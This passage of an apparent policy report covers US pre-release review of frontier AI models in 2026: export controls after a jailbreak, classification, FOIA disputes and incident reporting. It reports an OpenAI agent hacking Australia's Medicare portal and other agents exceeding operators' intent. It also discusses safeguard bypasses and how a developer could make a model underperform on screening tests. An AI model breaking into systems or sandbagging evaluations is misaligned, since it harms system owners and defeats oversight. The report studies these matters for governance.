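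It also treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The department might reply that giving access amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy a model's skills by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this argument because the same rule lets a company give compiled software to a foreigner in the United States without a license, even though the recipient could laboriously reconstruct the source code.

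The department gave Anthropic no written details of its concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. When members asked who had analyzed the risk, he named CAISI. No other department had formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

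Anthropic's main objection was that the finding was trivial. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any ability the Amazon researchers had found. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and officials may have feared that a minor flaw in the safeguards pointed to a more serious one. That fear was reasonable, because only the safeguards kept the public from using the hacking skills of Mythos 5. But it was a reason to have CAISI test the safeguards again, which it could have done before anyone ordered a withdrawal.

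Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. Four members of the House, two from each party, raised similar concerns in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials first told the developer about the problem, whether the developer had a chance to fix it, whether other models had the same capability, and what would end the restriction.

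On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is awkward for the department, which issued its order in response to a hole in the old safeguards.

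A dispute over one jailbreak gave the government a say in models that Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes a letter in which Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on releases of "future models". He also reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research.

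### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, the White House offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it.

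On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and that officials responded with feedback. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need a staged release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

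In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version stayed below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI admitted that no benchmark can cover every way of using a model, but argued that approving customers one by one also keeps the best tools from defenders and should not become "the long-term default".

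CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to the public on July 9. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not describe them. Without those details, it's hard to judge whether the changes fixed flaws serious enough to justify the two weeks that defenders lost to the restriction.

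### The dispute over "voluntary"

When news organizations reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". On this account, the order bars mandatory licensing and OpenAI simply agreed to a request.

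Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued when the president signed the order that it would create involuntary licensing in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval.

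Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the government now licenses models in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government determines what standards a powerful model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. As evidence that developers feel compelled to comply, he points out that OpenAI accepted restrictions two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he warns of hypothetical abuses, such as a president secretly giving one political party early access before an election, or holding back a model that competes with a company the president's family has invested in. Conner (2026) still used the term "de facto" licensing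 in October, in *The Many Open Questions*.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which is usually skeptical of regulation, was more favorable. Its scholar Kristian Stout praised the order on the day it was signed because it rejected mandatory licensing. But he warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review with classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". He cites the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave officials a way to decrypt messages. Stout also doubts that each new model adds enough risk to justify a separate review, and fears a bottleneck that only the richest developers can get through.

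The White House is right about the order but not about the situation developers face. Anthropic needed a license for more than two weeks, although the requirement came from export law. OpenAI needed none, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. The critics' best evidence is Kessler's testimony in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the order's pathway. Developers have good reason to take him seriously, because he would sign or enforce such restrictions.

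The threat may be weaker than it looks, because a court could rule that access to a model is not an export. Reddy considers whether developers might stop taking part and make the framework irrelevant, but thinks this unlikely after the events of the summer. A company would risk losing weeks of sales while it waited for a ruling. "Licensing" is in some ways too generous a word for this arrangement, because companies that apply for an ordinary license can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal.

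### Possible responses and appeals

Officials are more likely to overreact to a bad finding if they haven't decided beforehand what they can do about it. De Mooy proposes that every review should end in one of a fixed set of decisions, each with written reasons. Developed a little further, the responses could look like this:

| Response | When it makes sense | Evidence it should require | How the company can object |
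|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company can fix the fault quickly | A result that the company can reproduce | A written reply |
| Release with conditions | An extra safeguard would contain the danger | Tests of the version that the company plans to release | A second team repeats the disputed test |
| Staged release | Defenders need a head start | Specific repairs that early users can make, published criteria for choosing them, and an end date | Review by an official outside the testing agency, also open to customers who were left out |
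| Short delay | A serious result needs confirmation | A list of the missing evidence and a date for getting it | The company may release the model when the date passes |
| Temporary order to restrict or withdraw a model | Severe harm is likely and the company refuses to act | A written finding under a named law, with a second agency's assessment | A hearing before a judge within days |
| Lasting court order | No safeguard makes the danger acceptable | Proof to a judge that milder measures would fail | Appeal to a higher court and regular review |

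Officials could start from a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to decide how serious a jailbreak is. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires and how easily other people could obtain it. Developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so CAISI should decide which response each score justifies.

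On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have received a low score for capability, because weaker models could do the same things. The appropriate response would then have been advice, followed by the new classifier that Anthropic trained anyway. A jailbreak that let beginners attack power grids would justify an immediate restriction. If officials weren't sure which kind of jailbreak they were dealing with, they could have asked for a narrower measure first. Since its return, Fable 5 has sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to do this temporarily with every cybersecurity request, while customers continued to use Fable for everything else.

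Comparing a new model with existing ones provides important evidence, but it can mislead. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one released, models can become much more dangerous over time without triggering a response. Testers should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed group of older ones, and check whether defenders have caught up in the meantime.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what would happen if the 30 days ran out while testers and the developer still disagreed. De Mooy answers that the company should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This rightly puts the burden on the government, but CAISI should be able to extend the review once, for a fixed period, if it has already found signs of serious danger.

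A company also needs to know enough about a decision to challenge it. De Mooy would give it a written explanation, redacted only narrowly for national security. The company would also have a clear way to get the restriction lifted and could appeal to another authority. That authority needs people with security clearances and technical knowledge who did not take part in the original decision.

Appeals have to be quick as well. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government over the Fable restriction, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Export-control law also exempts most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Conner wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts and perhaps reserve for itself the power to override restrictions.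 Congress would probably act too slowly to help a company whose model is unavailable for two weeks, but it could make every restriction expire after a month or two unless a judge extends it.

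## Handling classified and proprietary information

A developer that wants to challenge a restriction needs to know what the testers found, but some of those findings may be secret. The government classifies its own secrets, and separate laws protect companies' secrets. Officials can invoke both protections to withhold a single document, as they did in October 2026 when they refused to release anything about the scheme for early access to models.

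### Who may classify and who may read

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, contains most of the rules on classification. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can classify new information. They choose one of three levels according to the harm they expect from disclosure: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to describe that harm, and the government must own, produce or control the information. A developer's private test results are therefore not classified just because they are alarming.

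The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Outsiders can rarely enforce this rule because they would need to see the information to show that an official had broken it.

To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, which requires a background investigation and normally US citizenship. The reader must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning their work requires that particular document. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance may not browse files on foreign hackers. To read the most sensitive intelligence, people go to a secure room, leave their phones outside and use computers on a separate network. They can't take notes back to their desks, a serious obstacle for engineers, who normally solve problems by sharing logs with colleagues.

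Classification also carries over from one document to the next. Suppose the NSA learns from a secret source that foreign hackers get into water utilities through a certain type of industrial controller. CAISI turns the method into a test task, and a new model solves it. A tester who describes this result has to mark the paragraph Secret because it reveals the method. The tester needs no special authority to do this, since anyone who repeats or paraphrases classified information must keep its marking. The whole document takes the highest marking of any paragraph, so one Secret paragraph makes a forty-page report Secret.

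Somebody can remove that paragraph and release the rest, but only after a trained reviewer checks every page. Facts that are harmless separately may also be classified in combination. For example, scores on eight ordinary-looking tasks might together show which controllers worry the NSA.

According to NIST, CAISI's role is to lead unclassified evaluations. But its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, so its staff need to keep classified and unclassified results separate from the start. They can do much of this by drafting an unclassified report first and putting the classified findings in an annex.

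### Nuclear data that is "born secret"

Nuclear weapons data falls under the stricter "restricted data" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes it secret from the moment it is created, even if no official has classified it and the government doesn't own it.

In 1979, the government used the rule to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper published similar information. No appeals court decided whether the rule is compatible with freedom of the press.

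An AI model could create the same problem without a human author. If a model trained on public textbooks worked out a correct and unpublished detail of a bomb's design, its answer would probably be restricted data on a literal reading of the law. The company's staff might not realize this, because they wouldn't know whether the answer was correct, and the Energy Department couldn't easily tell them, since confirming it would reveal a secret. Criminal penalties for disclosure depend on intent or on reason to believe the information will harm the United States, so an employee who innocently read the answer would be at little risk of prosecution, but the company would still have a log it wasn't allowed to keep on an ordinary server.

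The simplest precaution is for the Energy Department's laboratories to ask the model nuclear questions on their own secure computers and give the company only a graded result. No court has decided whether a model's weights count as restricted data if they can produce it. If they do, publishing them could be a crime.

This rule doesn't cover findings about hacking or biology unless they also involve nuclear data. Congress could pass a similar law for them, but it would suit AI research poorly. Most knowledge about frontier models comes from private research, and a born-secret rule could make it illegal for a company's scientists to discuss their own discoveries. The government also has a narrower power to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, which a developer can avoid by not applying for a patent.

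### Company secrets and freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, with nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. Before 2019, lower courts often required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. That year, in a case about grocery stores' food stamp sales, the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by holding that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

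Training plans, customer lists and the design of a safeguard should easily qualify for withholding. CAISI's test scores are a harder case because CAISI produces them. A score of 18 out of 40 tasks reveals little that the company supplied, but the company would have a good argument for withholding a finding that its filter failed because it skips text in a certain encoding, since that reveals part of the company's design.

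Other laws make officials cautious. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authorization can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. An agency normally has to let a company object before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop the release. Nobody faces a comparable penalty for withholding too much. Classification creates the same imbalance, since a leak can be a crime but officials rarely face consequences for classifying something unnecessarily.

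NIST sometimes signs cooperative research and development agreements, which allow it to withhold jointly developed results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. CAISI has one with the nonprofit OpenMined. Five years covers several generations of AI models, so an agreement on pre-deployment access should specify which facts belong to the company and allow CAISI to publish its own scores after a fixed period.

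### Why testers have good reasons for secrecy

A model may do well on a published test only because it saw the questions in training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why a testing center wants some private questions. Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, said GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. On a public benchmark of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42 and 61 percent. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

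The wider gap doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public questions, because the two tests measure different skills. But with only the public benchmark, CAISI would have found it harder to question the developer's claim.

A published finding can also help attackers. If testers explain how they got past a safeguard before the developer has fixed it, anyone can copy the method. This is a good reason to wait for a fix, and security researchers often give software companies about 90 days before publishing a flaw. The case for waiting is weaker when a model's weights are public. GLM-5.2 never refused a request in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. Publishing this result may point some criminals to the model, but the warning helps defenders more. Criminals could discover the same thing themselves in an afternoon, and the developer cannot fix copies they have already downloaded.

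Some test questions could expose an intelligence source. If only one spy or intercepted message could have revealed a hacking method, a foreign government that recognizes the method in a test may be able to find the leak. Thieves can also use scores to decide which model is worth stealing, although developers already advertise many of those scores.

### What secrecy costs

The company may be unable to repair the fault. In the water utilities example, its engineers might learn only that the model did well on a secret hacking test. They could block every question about industrial controllers, which would also deny help to the people who maintain those controllers. Or they could guess what the testers asked and block the wrong thing.

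Companies that already have cleared staff and secure rooms have an advantage. A company needs a facility clearance to hold classified information, and one with foreign owners may first have to limit those owners' influence. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months. A startup that applied when it began training its first frontier model might still be waiting when it released its second, while larger competitors could already read classified findings on why their models had failed.

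Outside scientists can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI acknowledged that its scores on the public programming benchmark tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget. It also found that a prompt supplied by Z.ai raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent, and it reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its own setup for errors. CAISI could not have run any of these checks if all the tests had been secret and nobody else had run them. An error of a few points could decide whether a model counts as "covered", and if the tests were secret, only the people who made the error could look for it.

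Congress and the public can't tell whether the agency does its job well. If no dangerous model reaches the market, the testers may have stopped one, or there may have been none to find. Secrecy makes it hard to distinguish a skilled agency from one that approves everything or one that delays companies the president dislikes.

### The June 2026 halt to CAISI's publications

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo described this as a pause while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, and said it followed growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The administration has not published the instruction, so its exact wording and end date are unknown.

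On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who was formally responsible for CAISI, only received a copy, along with the NSA's director and several others.

Budd accepted much of the security argument. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt models' data. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had earned the trust of leading developers. He noted that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

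Three weeks later, on July 17, CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on July 8. Nobody has reported that Budd's letter prompted the release. The same month, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, while its developer, Moonshot, was still preparing to release the weights. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI's posts also included an entry on GLM-5.3, released in August, and new guidance on incidents and on measuring how much a model helps its users.

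This contradicts the Associated Press's broader statement in November, carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". What seems to have stopped is reports devoted to American models. Even that needs a qualification, because the GLM-5.2 assessment includes the scores of American models for comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the results were:

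| Model | Share of possible steps completed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 41% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 21% |

For these tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off. So after the halt, CAISI published a measure of how well Mythos Preview could hack, even though concern about Mythos had been one reason for the halt. Officials evidently accepted some disclosure about American models when it showed those models ahead of a Chinese one.

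The halt also changed less than it first appears, because CAISI had not regularly published its own assessments of American models. NIST's list shows no report devoted to testing an American model after the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, about a year and a half before the instruction, though CAISI did contribute to companies' accounts of their safeguards in 2025. The larger loss is probably the reports CAISI might have written about Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, when the government was restricting those models and the public had most reason to ask why.

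NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but CAISI had published only a few. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, presumably including the two from July. That leaves three by May, plus the two joint tests of American models from 2024, or roughly one report for every eight evaluations. The ratio is inexact because one report can cover several models or tests.

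CAISI's reports on Chinese models also became narrower. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party positions and to publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general skills, hacking, security and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He asked for answers by September 1.

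National security does not explain this omission well, because a score for how often a Chinese model repeats official propaganda would not help anyone break into a computer. The administration may have had diplomatic reasons or changed its priorities, but it has not explained the decision.

Publication delays also predate the June instruction. The *Just Security* article, by a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The government then kept the results internal for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. A publication deadline might have helped with that delay, but a rule against political interference would not have.

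### The framework of August 2026 and the lawsuit

The second case concerns the rules for testing. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August and then briefed only selected companies on it, so the others had to rely on leaks. The executive order requires classification only for the process that measures hacking skills, but it doesn't require the government to publish the rest.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), relying on Axios' reporting, quotes one official who seemed to concede that the framework was unclassified but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sent FOIA requests on August 7 to the National Cyber Director's office, Kratsios's office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework,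 its legal basis, the names of participating companies and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked a judge to speed up the process. It argued that the information would lose much of its value if it came late. California's legislature was voting on its own AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and businesses were investing under rules they couldn't read.

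The first documents arrived quickly but revealed little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from Kratsios's office that were almost entirely blacked out. They showed that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides agreed on how to proceed.

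On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did provide a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another law requires secrecy), 5 (privileged communications) |
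| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The government's rules for reviewing the most capable AI models are seven pages long, and officials maintain that they can't safely release even part of one page. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires an agency to release any portion of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

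Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified. The official's remark in August suggests that nobody had classified the framework, or at least not all of it. But he may have spoken loosely, or officials may have classified it afterwards. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but they must decide document by document, with a senior official taking part or directing the work. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which is stronger than the usual wording for Secret and weaker than that for Top Secret, so the letter doesn't settle whether the framework was classified.

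For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with officials. The act fits a company's report of a software flaw better than a framework that officials wrote. Exemption 5 includes a privilege for internal deliberations, which protects drafts and advice, but courts are less willing to apply it to a finished policy that an agency uses. A separate privilege for presidential communications can protect finished documents, so the government might still succeed with it.

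The government has a better case for keeping some details secret than others. According to press reports that Protect Democracy cites, the framework requires a model under review to stay in a high-security environment, with logs of who uses it. Describing those security measures in detail would help someone trying to steal the model. It is much harder to see how an adversary could exploit the definition of a covered model, the length of a review or the procedure for disputing a result.

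The government says that it derived the names in the messages about trusted partners from confidential customer lists. This is plausible, since OpenAI gave officials such a list in June, and the earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information, but once officials help decide who gets early access, the list also records a government decision. The government could publish the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them, and ask each company whether it objects to being named.

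The index also has gaps. The only record the government cites on the framework's legal basis is a draft from nine days before President Trump signed the final order. No record appears to contain GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, which may mean the search missed them or nobody wrote them down. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order a partial release, but courts usually defer to the government on national security.

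### Testing the remedies

Public summaries are the most practical remedy, and CAISI has already written one. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used 30 private requests for help with hacking. It published the general subjects and the share of requests that each model answered, but not the requests themselves. It could do the same for American models once their developers have fixed the most serious faults. The main danger is that officials may publish only the summaries that favor American companies. Requiring a public summary of every completed review would make this harder.

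De Mooy recommends pairing the secret benchmark with a public screening rule. The rule would let companies predict whether a review applies to them, but it would also reveal something about the benchmark's threshold. For example, if the government announced that Mythos Preview was covered but GPT-5.5 was not, outsiders might infer from the models' ExploitBench scores that the threshold was somewhere between 41 and 57 percent on a similar test.

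A developer could exploit such a rule by making its model do badly on the public test, for example by training it to refuse. The rule should therefore apply to a version of the model without safeguards, and the government should be able to use the secret benchmark on any model that scores suspiciously low. Companies would then know when to call the government, and the questions that could expose intelligence sources would stay secret.

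Giving security clearances to a few employees at each company would help developers fix problems described in classified findings. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some staff at banks, utilities and other critical companies. At an AI developer, two or three engineers could read the full finding in a secure room and then suggest a fix. They could not tell their colleagues why the fix was needed, and some of the best people for the job would be ineligible because they are foreign citizens. Agencies should therefore also write a short unclassified instruction for the whole team, such as "strengthen the filter for requests about remote access to industrial equipment". Companies without cleared staff should receive the same instruction, or the clearances will increase the advantage of large companies.

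The clearances would not help independent scientists, but the federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve could do some of those scientists' work. Centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, so they could repeat part of a secret test and look for errors. However, several of them work mainly for the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department, so these centers would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the AI companies.

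Briefings to Congress can cover almost everything, because holding office gives members access to classified information. But most members have little technical help, and the committees that oversee science and commerce have less experience with secret material than the intelligence committees do. Members who learn of a problem in a secret briefing may also be unable to explain it publicly. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans. They couldn't say how, and the public found out only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Secret briefings are therefore a useful supplement to public reports but a poor replacement for them.

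Dates for declassification would need to be much shorter than usual. Under Executive Order 13526, officials choose a date or event when they classify something. The default is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. A score loses its sensitivity far sooner. By CAISI's estimate, the free GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking in June 2026 as Claude Opus 4.6 had been when Anthropic released it in February. After those four months, there was little reason to hide how well Opus 4.6 could hack, although a good test question might remain useful for years. A schedule could treat them differently:

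| Information | When it could become public |
|---|---|
| That a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended | When the review ends |
| Scores and a general description of the method | Six months later, or sooner if an open model reaches the same level |
| A technique for getting past safeguards | After the developer has fixed the fault and others have checked their own models |
| Test questions | When the testers stop using them |
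| The intelligence behind a question | Under the ordinary classification rules |

The first row follows De Mooy's principle that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. She would also require yearly statistics and, whenever a review leads to a restriction, a prompt public notice with reasons.

Officials can still miss a deadline or extend it, so De Mooy wants consequences. An agency that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency, and a public log would record every extension. If the failures continued, the agency's authority to run the reviews would lapse unless Congress renewed it. That last step may be too drastic, because it would end the tests that catch dangerous models along with the secrecy. Congress could instead withhold part of the budget of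 the office that refuses to publish, without cutting CAISI's funding for testing.

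## Reporting incidents and acting in an emergency

Developers can keep test scores secret for six months without much harm, but if a model has broken into someone else's computer, the owner needs to know quickly, because the flaw it used is still there and other agents may find it. The owner may be an organization that has never dealt with an AI company, such as a police department. In two cases from the summer of 2026, the people affected waited nearly three months to hear from the developer.

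### From detection to shared lessons

Incident reporting usually has six steps. Someone detects the incident, the developer sends a first notice, and the recipient works out how serious it is (triage). Someone then warns the people affected, the developer reports the causes and repairs, and other organizations learn from the result.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's breach of a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In November 2026 the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events.

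On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Detection took up to 54 days, and nobody outside the company could have made it faster.

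The first notice took another 29 days. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and offered a briefing.

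Triage was also slow. Services Australia staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They started validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to a duty officer would probably have saved most of that time.

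Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Before the announcement, government staff worried that OpenAI would go public first. A first notice should therefore propose a date for telling the public, which either side can bring forward if people need to protect themselves.

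The follow-up depends on evidence that is easily lost. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's concern that clues to an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the company notices. Developers therefore need to log their agents' actions in detail even before they have reason to suspect a problem.

Sharing lessons might have helped other testers that summer. Anthropic's model contacted the Philadelphia police on July 18, and UK AISI's agents attacked an open-source project on July 28. In both cases, as in OpenAI's earlier incident, an agent with live internet access did something its operators had not intended. A warning from OpenAI in June could have led Anthropic and UK AISI to restrict that access, but OpenAI apparently had not yet noticed its incident.

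### Deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a reportable incident in almost identical words but set different deadlines. The table is based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final New York text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the EU's Code of Practice as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

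| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
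| What they report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer and so materially raises catastrophic risk | The same | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| First report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
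| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | None at fixed intervals |

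New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Companies may follow the code to show that they comply with the act, but they can also prove compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Even so, the code's deadlines are an obvious benchmark for judging any delay.

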